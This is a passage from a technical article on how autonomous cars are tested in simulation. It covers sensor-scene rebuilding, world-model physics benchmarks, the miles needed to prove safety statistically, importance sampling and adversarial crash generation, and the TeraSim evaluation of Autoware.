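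A high total can also hide a poor collision rate, the component that a safety tester needs most. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a model trained by imitation on 52 days of human driving with models that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. The imitator had the highest realism score, 0.755 against 0.725 for the best of the others, but it had a worse collision rate, so a tester who chose it for its score would get traffic that crashes too often.

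A more basic gap is that the challenge doesn't test how simulated traffic would respond to an unfamiliar car that does something the recorded one didn't, which is the situation in which log replay was inadequate. Each team also supplies the driver of the autonomous car, and the organisers score that driver by how well it imitates the recording. Montali and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing entries with driving software that the entrants don't control.

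*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests the same driving software in several kinds of simulated traffic, including rule-based drivers and drivers trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. If a car is safe in one kind of traffic and crashes in another, the result depends on the traffic model.

The challenge also leaves out anyone who enters the scene after the eight-second simulation begins, such as a child who steps out from behind a parked van, though a careful car has to allow for her.

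Testers often want to choose how the other drivers behave, but this can make the simulation less realistic. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* introduces a model with separate settings for safety, road-keeping, speed and acceleration. Its realism score was 0.7145, even though its makers selected the best of 128 attempts. In an early version, the setting for lower speed mostly made cars stop, and 76 percent stalled. Choosing a destination seems easier than choosing a driving style. In RLFTSim, giving vehicles a destination cut the share that missed it from about 17 to 9 percent, while the realism score fell only from 0.7830 to 0.7819.

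### Rebuilding a recorded scene

The challenge represents each road user as a box moving on a map. That is enough to test how a car plans, but the car's perception software needs images and lidar points. Recorded sensor data shows the street only from where the car drove, so developers rebuild the scene in three dimensions to test the whole system away from that path.

A common method, Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a cloud of soft coloured blobs, often millions of them. A program starts with a rough cloud, draws it from the real camera's position, and compares the result with the recorded image. It then adjusts the position, size, colour and transparency of the blobs to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the cloud closely reproduces the recorded images, and the program can draw the street from a new position, such as the next lane. Moving vehicles usually have their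 own clouds, so an engineer can shift or remove them.

A simulated view from a new position can be wrong even where the view from the recorded position was perfect. Suppose a road sign stood 20 metres straight ahead of the recorded camera, but the program has placed it at 22 metres and made it slightly larger. The error is invisible from the recorded position, but the sign appears 4.5 centimetres out of place from half a metre to the side, and 27 centimetres from 3 metres to the side. The error grows in proportion to the sideways distance. Lidar and further images from the moving car help locate the sign, but they can't supply surfaces the car never saw, such as the far side of a parked van.

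*ViSE* (2025) describes major geometric distortion and "a collapse in texture realism" once the viewpoint leaves the range of the recording. It was an entry in RealADSim, a challenge that uses streets cars had driven several times so that researchers can measure how well a method draws views from outside the path it learned from.

*SymDrive* (2025) compares methods on views 3 metres to the side of the recorded path, close to the width of a lane. In one test, detection software looks for vehicles in the drawn image, and the overlap between where it finds them and where they should be is scored from 0 to 1. An established splatting method scored 0.498, while SymDrive, which uses a network to repair damaged parts of the view, scored 0.582. Such a network fills gaps with what streets usually look like, so the repaired view may leave out a bin or a child that was really there.

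Flaws in rebuilt images don't always change the driving much. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests one driving network on both real and rebuilt images. With the rebuilt images, the network was noticeably worse at identifying the parts of the scene, but its driving score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. This is good evidence that rebuilt images can be adequate for testing, at least for that network. But the comparison needs a real image of each view, so it can't cover positions where no camera has been.

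### What Waymo's world model adds

Unlike splatting, which can only rearrange a recorded street, Waymo's world model can generate a new one. It can learn from Genie 3's general training videos how snow lies on a bridge or how an animal walks. Ordinary video contains no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to also produce the three-dimensional points that a Waymo car's lidar would return.

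Engineers can control the model through driving actions. It then generates what the sensors would receive along whatever path the simulated car takes, which makes closed-loop testing possible. Engineers can also edit the scene layout by placing other road users, changing the traffic signals or redrawing the road. Text is the most flexible control because engineers can use it to create an entire scene or alter a recorded one.

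Waymo claims that scenes rebuilt with splatting break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, while its own model "maintains good realism and consistency". Waymo supports this with videos, but its announcement has no error figures and no comparison between generated and real lidar. Waymo also doesn't report there whether the driving software acts the same way in a real scene and a generated copy of it. The company admits that quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations, and presents a more efficient version of the model as the solution, again without measurements.

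The company could measure much of this by giving the model the first seconds of one of its own recorded drives and the steering that followed, then comparing the generated sensor data with what the car recorded. No such check exists for the rarest scenes, where a world model is most useful. If no Waymo car has ever encountered an elephant, Waymo has no lidar record of one, and the model has to combine what it learned from videos of elephants with what it learned from lidar of other things.

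Converted dashcam footage falls in between. Waymo considers it the most realistic kind of simulation because it derives from a real drive. The model still has to infer the lidar data, but someone could drive a Waymo car down the same road and compare its readings with the simulated ones.

### Checking a simulator against a real car

To validate a simulator, engineers run the same test in it and in reality, then compare the outcomes that matter for safety. Suppose they move a pedestrian dummy into the path of a car travelling at 25 miles an hour on a test track, twenty times on dry asphalt and twenty times on wet. They copy the track, the dummy's movement and the weather into the simulator and run the same driving software. They then compare when the car started to brake, how much room it had left and whether it touched the dummy. A difference between the simulated and real images matters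 only if it changes one of these results.

Suppose the car stops with 2 metres to spare on the dry track and 2.1 metres in simulation, a difference well within the variation between real runs. On wet asphalt, it stops with 0.5 metres to spare in reality but 1.8 metres in simulation. The engineers can then rely on the simulator for this manoeuvre at this speed on dry roads, but they know it overestimates the stopping margin on wet roads. They have learned nothing about cyclists or about driving at 45 miles an hour.

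Finding a particular fault requires the simulated car and the real car to fail in the same scenes, though matching failure rates may be enough for estimating how often a car crashes. If the real car fails in 10 scenes out of 100 and the simulated car fails in 10 different ones, their failure rates match, but a developer relying on the simulation would miss all ten real faults and spend her time repairing ones that don't exist.

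Some small published tests compare simulated drives with the real ones they recreate. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) takes 50 recorded clips in which the car follows another vehicle or a vehicle cuts in, reruns the same onboard software in simulation, and measures how far the simulated car drifts from the real car's path. Simulated traffic and simulated vehicle motion can both cause drift, so the paper also reruns the clips using perception results from the real drive instead of simulated images. The two versions drifted by similar amounts, which suggests that the rebuilt images added little error. The clips covered ordinary driving over average distances of 110 and 180 metres.

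*Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilds an urban drive as a closed-loop simulation and runs an end-to-end driving network in it, using images from either Gaussian splatting or the simulator's ordinary graphics. The network behaved more as it had on the real road with the Gaussian splatting images. The evaluation covers a single real-world scenario.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares pure software simulation with real driving and with two hybrid methods that put a physical vehicle in a partly simulated test. It finds gaps in perception, because simulated images differ from real ones, and in actuation, because a physical vehicle doesn't carry out steering and braking commands exactly as the simulated one does. Better images can narrow the perception gap but not the actuation gap. Using a real vehicle helps narrow the actuation gap, but is too expensive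 to do for every simulated run. The study concludes that simulation is indispensable but insufficient by itself. It used a small-scale model vehicle on simple tracks and a simulator whose graphics were not fully photorealistic, so the gaps may be larger than a robotaxi company would find.

These comparisons test whether a car behaves the same way in simulation as on a real street, mostly in uneventful traffic. Crash records from real roads provide another check, but only after the cars are in service.

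### Scenes that look real and move wrongly

Missy Cummings complains that developers build and validate their cars with the same simulated data. This is most worrying if a generated street can look right and still be wrong, as could happen with braking. On a level road, a car at speed v needs a distance of at least v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 15 metres a second, that is about 14 metres when μ is 0.8, as on dry asphalt, and 38 metres when μ is 0.3, as on snow. A generated video in which a car stops on snow within 14 metres may look smooth, but software trained on it would brake too late.

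In *VehDyn*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested twelve video world models for errors of this kind. They took the graphics from CARLA, an open driving simulator, and the vehicle motion from CarSim, an engineering program that models tyres, suspension and how the car's weight shifts. They used every combination of vehicle, friction, manoeuvre, speed, scene and lighting, 10,080 in all, so two videos that differ only in friction show what friction alone should change. The models generated their own versions of these drives, and software recovered the car's movement from each video.

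Most models got the path roughly right, with ten of the twelve within 20 percent of the reference. They did worse on whether the motion was physically possible and changed correctly with speed, friction and vehicle. DrivingWorld did best on this part of the test, at 91.6 percent of the reference, and every other model reached 83 percent or less. Visual quality was a poor guide to these motion scores. DrivingWorld ranked ninth for visual quality, and LTX-Video 2.5, which ranked first, came only eighth on motion.

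A model can also stay within the limits of physics and still be wrong. CogVideoX 1.5 broke tyre-grip limits least often but ranked only sixth for dynamics overall. Epona's cars, by contrast, responded to changing conditions in the right order but often accelerated or turned harder than any tyre would allow.

The ranking isn't entirely fair, because DrivingWorld and the other specialised driving models received the path to follow, while the general models had only an opening image and a written description. That difference can't fully explain the ranking, since the four driving models finished anywhere from first to eleventh. The benchmark also has limits that affect all twelve models. Its reference is a simulation, it shows one car without traffic, and recovering movement from video introduces errors. All but one of the models had trained on the benchmark's own data, so they might do worse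 on unfamiliar roads.

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested behaviour more directly by letting existing driving networks steer through generated streets. In closed loop, almost all the world models led to collisions or cars drifting off the road, including models whose images had seemed realistic in open loop. Perception software trained on real images sometimes lost 30 to 50 percent of its accuracy on attractive generated ones. The driving networks may have caused some of the crashes. An engineer who sees a crash in a generated street likewise can't tell whether the software or the street caused it.

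*A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) finds violations of momentum and energy conservation in generated crashes, as well as vehicles whose identity or appearance changes. For example, if a car moving at 10 metres a second hits a stationary car of equal weight and the two lock together, they should move off at 5 metres a second. If they move off at 8 in the video, their total momentum has increased when it should have stayed the same. Such errors matter less to a developer who only wants to know whether a crash occurs, since she can stop the simulation at the moment of contact. They matter more when estimating how badly a crash would injure someone, because that depends on what happens after contact.

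Recorded driving is mostly uneventful, so a world model has few examples of skids and impacts to learn from. *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (2026) proposes correcting impossible paths before the model renders them, and adding crashes and off-road driving simulated in CARLA to the training data. This may well produce better videos, but the model then learns its crash physics from another simulator. Wang and colleagues added CarSim to their benchmark because vehicle motion in game-engine simulators such as CARLA isn't meant as a reference for real dynamics.

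Even the newest general video models remain unreliable on basic physics. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (October 2026) tested eight of them on 40 tasks in mechanics, optics, fluids and other fields, and the best scored 57.76 out of 100. None of the tasks involves driving, and scores varied widely between tasks, so the total is only indirect evidence about a specialised driving simulator. But fluids and optics matter on a flooded road, where a car has to judge from the look of the water whether to stop. Waymo's cars have misjudged this on real streets. Replaying those incidents with generated water, and comparing the cars' behaviour with what they did on the road, could show whether the company's simulator would have exposed the fault. A video of a flooded cul-de-sac can't show that.

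## Whether rare crashes can be found and counted in simulation

Even with a simulator that reproduced every street perfectly, a tester would have two separate tasks. One is to find failures so that engineers can repair them. The other is to estimate the rate of failures, such as crashes per million miles, so that someone can decide whether the car is safe enough to carry passengers, or to carry them again after a halt. A single crash scene can be enough for the first task, provided it could really happen. To estimate a rate, the tester must also know how often each scene would occur in ordinary traffic, no matter how many scenes the simulator produces.

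### How far a car would have to drive

The obvious way to measure a car's failure rate is to drive it and count the failures. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles this would take. If a car has a chance F of a fatal failure in any one mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the car's rate is below F, a tester needs it to drive enough miles without a fatal failure that a car with rate F would have only a 5 percent chance of doing the same. That number of miles is the n for which (1 − F)^n = 0.05.

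Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so n is about 3/F. After n miles without a death, the upper bound on the death rate is therefore about 3/n per mile.

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

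The same rule works for any series of independent trials. If an operator's repaired cars pass 3,000 closed freeway lanes without entering one, the operator can say with 95 percent confidence that they would enter fewer than about one in 1,000. But the closures have to vary as they do on the road, because a test on 3,000 near-copies of one closure in Phoenix would show little about how the cars handle others.

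Kalra and Paddock also worked out the two harder cases of measuring the rate and showing that the car beats human drivers.

| What the tester wants to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
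| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car is 20 percent better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent takes 96 deaths, because random variation is too large with fewer. The last row is for a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. Smaller improvements take far more miles to detect. Showing that the car's death rate is 5 percent lower than that of human drivers would take 215 billion miles.

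*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This would matter when judging a fleet after only two or three deaths. It doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula above. It is also a weak objection to the larger distances, because they all involve more than 30 deaths, and Kalra and Paddock considered the approximation acceptable above that number.

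Injuries are common enough for a large fleet to measure. Waymo's claim about injury crashes is based on more than 270 million miles, well above the 161 million in the table. But showing a 20 percent improvement in deaths would require about forty times the miles Waymo has driven, and the software would change many times during that driving.

Simulation shortens the wait but doesn't eliminate it. Waymo's Carcraft reached 8 million simulated miles a day in 2017. At that rate, simulating 11 billion miles of ordinary traffic would take almost four years, and the result would apply to only one version of the software.

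### Searching for the likeliest crash

A tester who only wants to find failures can skip the uneventful miles. In adaptive stress testing, a search program chooses what happens around the car at each moment. A pedestrian may speed up, the vehicle ahead may brake, or a sensor's distance reading may be off by half a metre. A model of ordinary traffic assigns each of these events a probability. The program receives a large reward if the run ends in a collision and a penalty for every unlikely event it used.

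The penalty is the negative logarithm of the event's probability. Probabilities multiply along a run, and logarithms turn that product into a sum, so the crash with the smallest total penalty is the most likely one. For example, a pedestrian might cross against the light, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, just as a sensor detects her late, with a probability of 1 in 10, which gives this path to a crash a probability of 1 in 10,000. The program would rank it above a path in which three drivers each do something with a probability of 1 in 100, which has a probability of 1 in a million. Without the penalty, the program could produce crashes that teach engineers nothing useful, such as a pedestrian sprinting into the side of the car.

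*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes adaptive stress testing as a sequence of decisions that a program learns to make by tree search or reinforcement learning. With either method, the program runs many simulations and returns more often to choices that brought the car close to a collision.

The probability of a crash is the total probability of all the paths that lead to one, so it can be much higher than the probability of the most likely path. For example, one fault might cause a crash in only one way, with a probability of 1 in a million, while another might cause a crash in 10,000 slightly different ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. The second fault would cause a hundred times as many crashes, but the program would report the first because it has the most likely single path.

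The share of the program's runs that end in a crash isn't a useful measure, because it rises as the program gets better at causing crashes, even if the car stays the same.

The search can also be a poor way to find faults. Do and colleagues warn that a program rewarded for collisions may keep producing a few kinds of easy crash, or exploit a flaw in the simulator. Two crashes may earn the same reward even though the car recognised the danger too late in one and steered unstably in the other. A long list of collisions may therefore contain very few different faults.

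### Making crashes common and correcting the count

Liu and Feng's shortcut, importance sampling, can estimate a crash rate. The tester makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation, then corrects the crash count to account for this. The method can save many runs when a car crashes in only one run in a million.

With plain sampling, the tester runs ordinary simulated traffic and divides the number of crashes by the number of runs. Chance makes the number of crashes vary by about its own square root. If she expects 100 crashes, the count will typically be off by about 10, or 10 percent. At a rate of one crash per million runs, she needs 100 million runs to expect 100 crashes.

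She then changes the traffic so that one run in ten ends in a crash. Crashes are now 100,000 times too common, so she counts each as a hundred-thousandth of a crash. If every crash has this same weight, the only uncertainty is in the share of runs that crash. When that share is q, the relative error after N runs is √((1 − q)/(qN)). When q is 1/10, this is 3/√N, which falls to 10 percent at 900 runs. She expects about 90 crashes in those runs. Dividing 90 by 900 and then by 100,000 gives the correct rate of one in a million, using less than a hundred-thousandth of the runs she would need for the same precision in unchanged traffic.

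A run's weight is its probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the changed traffic. This correction works only if the changed traffic can produce every kind of crash that ordinary traffic can.

Suppose the car has two equally likely types of failure: it hits vehicles that cut in, and it fails to detect pedestrians in low sun. The tester fills her simulated traffic with dangerous cut-ins but never simulates low sun. Again about 90 of her 900 runs end in a crash, but each now counts as 1/200,000 of a crash, because cut-ins cause only half of the real total. She estimates one crash in two million runs, with a standard error of 10 percent. The true rate is twice as high, ten standard errors from her estimate, but she can't tell this from her results. With 90,000 runs, the standard error would shrink to 1 percent, but her estimate would still be about half the true rate.

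Changing the traffic so that the missing failure can occur, but rarely does, helps surprisingly little. Suppose the changed traffic produces a low-sun crash once in 100,000 runs. If many testers each did 900 runs, more than 99 in 100 would never see such a crash and would report about half the true rate. A tester who did see one would give it a weight of 1/20 and report a rate more than fifty times too high. The method is "unbiased" because the average over all these testers is exactly right, but hardly any of them gets a useful answer.

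### Changing as little of the traffic as possible

Weights cause another problem on a long drive, because the weights from each moment are multiplied together. If a tester doubles the chance of a dangerous move at each of 20 moments, a run with all 20 moves weighs less than a millionth as much as a run with none. The estimate can then depend on a few heavily weighted runs. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that the efficiency of importance sampling falls exponentially as the number of variables grows.

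The solution was to make only the driver who poses the greatest threat more dangerous, and only at critical moments, while the rest of the simulated traffic behaves normally. The tester applies importance sampling to that driver's choices at those moments and plain sampling to everything else. This suits road crashes because about 91.5 percent of fatal injuries in American crashes in 2018 occurred in crashes involving only one or two vehicles.

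Feng and colleagues modelled ordinary driving on recordings from instrumented cars in Michigan, using only highway driving between 20 and 40 metres a second (about 45 to 90 miles an hour), in daylight and on dry roads. Once a second, every simulated driver chooses one of 33 actions (a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations). The probability of each action is based on how often real drivers took it in a similar position. Over about 20,000 simulated kilometres, speeds and gaps between vehicles had nearly the same distributions as in the recordings.

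To identify which driver is the greatest threat, the program has to predict how the tested car will react. Testers usually can't inspect that car's software, so the program predicts its reaction with a stand-in model.

These choices could exclude some types of failure. The strongest braking among the 31 accelerations is 4 metres per second squared, but a car on dry asphalt can brake about twice as hard. The simulated traffic therefore has no drivers who slam on their brakes in an emergency, and a tester couldn't find out whether the car would hit one. Less obviously, if the tested car has a weakness that the stand-in model lacks, the program would only by chance increase the frequency of scenes that expose it.

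### The "curse of rarity"

Deciding when a simulated driver should do something dangerous is also a learning problem. Feng, Sun and colleagues explain why it is hard in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). A network learning to test cars gets useful information only from moments close to a crash, which are so rare that their signal is lost among the uneventful ones. The researchers call this the "curse of rarity". Collecting more driving data doesn't solve it, because nearly all of the new data is uneventful too.

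The researchers deleted the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. In one trial, a network controlled the eight vehicles closest to the tested car and received 20 points whenever that car crashed. The deletion removed 80.5 percent of the runs completely and 99.3 percent of all time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical network trained on all the data made no progress.

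Counting crashes requires a different reward. A network that causes as many crashes as possible may concentrate on one easy kind, as in adaptive stress testing, so Feng and colleagues rewarded the network for reducing the statistical error of the weighted crash rate.

On 400-metre drives along a simulated two-lane highway, plain sampling needed 190 million drives to reach a chosen precision, while the new method needed an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. In a simulated copy of a busy German roundabout, plain sampling needed 8.9 million drives and the new method needed 3,760. Across all the experiments, the new method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster.

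In the highway simulations, crashes happened in 3.21 of every 1,000 drives with the new method, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. If all crashes had carried equal weight, the method would have cut the number of drives needed by about the same factor, to some 9,400. It needed nearly ten times that many because some crashes counted for much more than others.

Feng and colleagues then checked the new method by running about 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic and 3.15 million with the method. After weighting, the two sets of results agreed within the precision of the test on the types of crash, their severity and the distribution of near misses. This is strong evidence that the method can count crashes correctly within a simulation.

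For comparison, the researchers also trained a network on the traffic it was generating at the time. The method seemed to work because crashes became much more common during training, but its weighted crash rate was too low. They found the error by comparing that rate with the results of ordinary simulation, and they explain mathematically why this training method can produce underestimates. They could run so many ordinary drives because the tested cars were driving models. A tester who could run that many with complete robotaxi software wouldn't need a shortcut.

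### A complete driving system in TeraSim

Liu and colleagues used these methods in their October 2026 assessment of Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system. Autoware drove through a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, and the open-source simulator TeraSim supplied the other traffic. The researchers acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as a commercial system such as Waymo's.

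The driving exam covered 14 skills. To test how the car responds when another vehicle cuts in, the researchers took 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset and described each by the gap and the difference in speed. They graded possible test cases by how hard the car would have to brake compared with human drivers. A case was medium risk, for example, if it required braking that only the hardest-braking 1 to 10 percent of drivers had used. They excluded trivial cases and those beyond any human driver's ability, then selected 36 of the rest, favoring the riskier ones. Autoware ran each case three times, and a collision in any run would have meant failing the skill.

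Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills, including cut-ins. It collided in 79 percent of the cases with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and in 71 percent of those with an oncoming vehicle in its lane. It also failed unprotected left turns, where it collided in less than 3 percent of cases. These percentages do not directly measure how often Autoware would crash on a road, because the exam contains far more dangerous cases than ordinary traffic does.

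To estimate the crash rate, Liu and colleagues had the car drive whole laps of Mcity, past traffic lights and through roundabouts. They first adjusted the simulated traffic until its human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. The mix of crash types was close to that of Ann Arbor. They then made the traffic more dangerous and ran about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours. After weighting the results to correct for the added danger, Autoware's estimated crash rate was one per 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

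Importance sampling is hardly necessary for a car that crashes this often, because plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, a tiny fraction of what Carcraft simulated in a day. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same number of crashes would take 33 million miles. The assessment shows that the procedure works with a complete driving system, but it doesn't test whether the estimate stays accurate at the low crash rates of a good robotaxi.

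The accuracy of the human benchmark would also matter more for a better car. A simulator records every contact, and TeraSim's lowest severity level includes impacts below 5 miles an hour, but official records miss many minor crashes. Kalra and Paddock estimate that the total number of American crashes is about twice the reported number. A similar gap in Michigan's figures would not change the result for a car that is 1,000 times worse than human drivers, but it could for one that is 20 percent better.

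The laps were more convincing as a search for faults. At a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path when another vehicle edged in, then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions, so a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it. The developers confirmed and fixed the fault. In another case, Autoware had priority in a roundabout and didn't respond to an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path, which led to several crashes. It also stopped in the middle of a junction because it predicted that a vehicle facing a red light would drive through. This last fault was already in Autoware's manual, but the test found it without using any knowledge of the software.

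None of these laps tested Autoware's perception, because Liu and colleagues gave it the exact positions of the other road users instead of simulated images and lidar data. Failing to see a pedestrian in glare, or mistaking a flooded road for a dry one, therefore couldn't cause a crash. If perception errors cause a large share of a car's crashes, its true crash rate is higher than the estimate, and the error bar doesn't account for the difference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect to add simulated sensor data.

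Liu and colleagues also ran a few tests with real cars at Mcity. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 faced a robotic platform carrying a dummy vehicle in five tests and a dummy child in five others, and passed all ten. Even if these had been independent random trials, ten passes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 percent, by the exact formula behind the 3/n rule. They present the tests only as a demonstration that the method works on a track.

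### Crashes that could really happen

Many researchers try to generate realistic crashes without estimating how often they happen. A program designed to cause collisions tends to produce drivers who seem to be trying to hit the robotaxi, rather than drivers who make mistakes. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared real crashes with those from two older generators in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*. Real drivers usually braked increasingly hard during the last four seconds, while the generated ones mostly kept accelerating. A robotaxi that learns to escape the generated drivers may not learn to deal with someone who notices the danger late and brakes.

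Peng and colleagues' own system, CrashSim, uses a traffic model trained on ordinary driving, because crash records are too few and too varied to train one on. A second model, which can interpret images and text, chooses a type of crash that could develop in a recorded scene, taking account of how common each type is. CrashSim then finds a similar real crash in a small library and adapts its timing and movements to the new street. The system produced more than 4,000 crashes and near misses. The drivers' reactions and the mix of crash types were closer to those in real crashes than the older generators' were.

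But that mix comes from human drivers, and a robotaxi may crash for other reasons. Matching it also doesn't show how often crashes happen per mile driven.

*Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps generated scenes realistic with a penalty similar to the one in adaptive stress testing. Its program starts with a model of normal traffic and alters it to push a few vehicles towards a collision. For each scene, the program calculates how much more likely the scene is under the altered model than under the normal one. The penalty is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, so it grows as the altered model moves further from normal traffic. The program also rules out vehicles that couldn't plausibly be involved, such as parked cars that block nobody.

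The program found 9 percent more collisions than the best competing method on one public dataset, and up to 21 percent more on another. Guo and colleagues then made the driving software more robust by training it on the crashes the program had found. But a scene used for training can no longer serve as an independent test of the retrained software.

A crash can be realistic and still reveal no fault in the car under test. Suppose a vehicle cuts in 10 metres ahead while driving 10 metres a second slower. A driver who needs 0.75 seconds to react has 2.5 metres left when she starts to brake. She would have to brake at 20 metres per second squared, which no ordinary car can do. If the vehicle cuts in 20 metres ahead, she has 12.5 metres left and needs to brake at only 4 metres per second squared, so a robotaxi that crashes in this second case has a fault to repair.

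Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a generator, CARS, to produce crashes that a "careful and competent" driver, as modelled in a United Nations regulation, would have avoided. This driver would have avoided 88.7 percent of the crashes that CARS produced in city traffic, about twice the share for the best of the other generators they tested. Only 0.04 percent of the scenes contained physically impossible movements.

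Whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on which model of a careful driver the tester uses. The avoidable share was 79.7 percent under one alternative model and 97.1 percent under another, and 73.8 percent of crashes were avoidable under all three models. At German roundabouts, the share under the main model fell to 57.5 percent. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because the model driver mainly brakes, which leaves fewer ways to escape when vehicles approach from the side.

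Filtering out unavoidable crashes makes sense for finding faults, but it would distort a crash rate, because passengers are hurt in those crashes too. It may also set too low a standard for robotaxis, which can see in every direction and react faster than people, and so could be expected to avoid some crashes that a careful human couldn't.

The SPHINX system, by contrast, looks for the car's weaknesses before creating new scenes. It examines which parts of the image influenced the driving network, how uncertain the network was, and whether its steering was stable. A second model uses this evidence to write a diagnosis and propose scenes that target the suspected weakness. If the network reacted too late to an oncoming vehicle, for example, the new scenes require it to recognise such vehicles early. This could reduce the number of near-identical crashes, but only if the diagnosis is correct.

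All four systems can give an engineer better crash scenes to work on, but none of them, as described, estimates how often the tested car would crash per mile.

### What a coverage score leaves out

To know when they have tested enough, developers need to know what share of the situations that matter on the road, weighted by frequency and harm, their tests have included. Nobody can calculate that share, because nobody has a complete list of those situations. The scores developers can calculate measure only how much of their own list they have tested.

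*Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) describes encounters with pedestrians and cyclists by five quantities, including the car's speed and the angle at which the other person approaches. It divides these quantities into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 steps and measures what share of each quantity's steps appears in at least one test. After more than 1,000 simulated runs, the score was 100 percent.

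The score treats each quantity separately, and no quantity has more than nine steps, so nine well-chosen runs would have been enough for a perfect score. But crashes depend on combinations. The steps can be combined in 15,120 ways, and a thousand runs can cover fewer than 7 percent of them. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report that they tested 87 percent of the combinations they had identified as especially dangerous. That figure is more informative, but it depends on their judgment of what is dangerous.

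A tester can set a higher standard by requiring every pair of steps, which would take at least 72 runs here, or every full combination. Each added quantity, such as rain or the pedestrian's height, multiplies the number of full combinations. Even a complete set would include no car speed above 50 kilometres an hour, because the scale ends there.

Crash statistics allow a score that accounts for how often each type of crash happens. The 14 skills in the Autoware exam correspond to crash types that made up 63.3 percent of the crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. These types include every kind of collision between vehicles in the local records, as well as crashes with pedestrians, so the remaining crashes were presumably mostly single-vehicle crashes. Driving into floodwater or a closed construction zone would fall into this remaining group. A crash type also counts in full toward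 the 63.3 percent even if the exam includes only one version of it. Liu and colleagues call this "reasonable coverage" and say that the 14 skills may not represent everything in their operating domain.

An operator could similarly sort its own recorded miles by road type, weather and time of day, then calculate what share falls into categories it has tested. This would reveal an obvious gap, such as a lack of simulated driving in rain at night, but it could miss a more specific one. In Phoenix, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. Before those crashes, a category like "city street, dry, daylight" would have counted as tested even if no test had included a vehicle being towed that way.

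Road driving can put an upper limit on how often unforeseen situations occur, but it can't establish what they are. If a fleet drives 200 million miles without meeting one, the 3/n rule suggests that they occur less than once in about 67 million miles. This limit applies only to the places and conditions in which the fleet drove, and only if somebody would have recognised an unforeseen situation when it appeared. It also doesn't measure how many people the next one might hurt.

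Fixing the faults exposed by each unforeseen hazard may not make the next such hazard much less likely. If there were 10,000 kinds of unforeseen hazard, and a car met each kind once in 100 billion miles, together they would occur once in 10 million miles. A fleet would meet about 20 of them in 200 million miles, almost certainly all different. Even if its engineers recreated all 20 in simulation and fixed every fault they found, the other 9,980 kinds would remain, and the fleet would keep meeting new hazards at almost the same rate as before.

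## Whether safety shown in simulation has held on the road

Waymo has published simulated tests in which its software handled dangerous situations better than human drivers, and its cars have since driven far enough for others to check their crash record. That record broadly agrees with the tests. But Waymo's cars have passed stopped school buses and driven into floodwater, and tests that count collisions are poorly suited to finding such faults.

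### Fatal crashes replayed in Chandler

Waymo's driverless taxis operate in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues looked up every fatal crash there from 2008 to 2017 to simulate what would have happened if Waymo's software had been driving. All six researchers worked for Waymo. They found 107 crashes and obtained usable records for 92. They had 72 left after excluding roads that had changed, roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour, and road users that a Waymo car couldn't stand in for, such as motorcyclists.

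An outside engineering firm reconstructed how each vehicle had moved before impact, without knowing that Waymo would use the results or why. In simulation, Waymo then replaced one driver at a time with its software. In 52 cases, this was the driver who had done something unexpected, such as running a red light, and in 39 it was the driver who had to respond.

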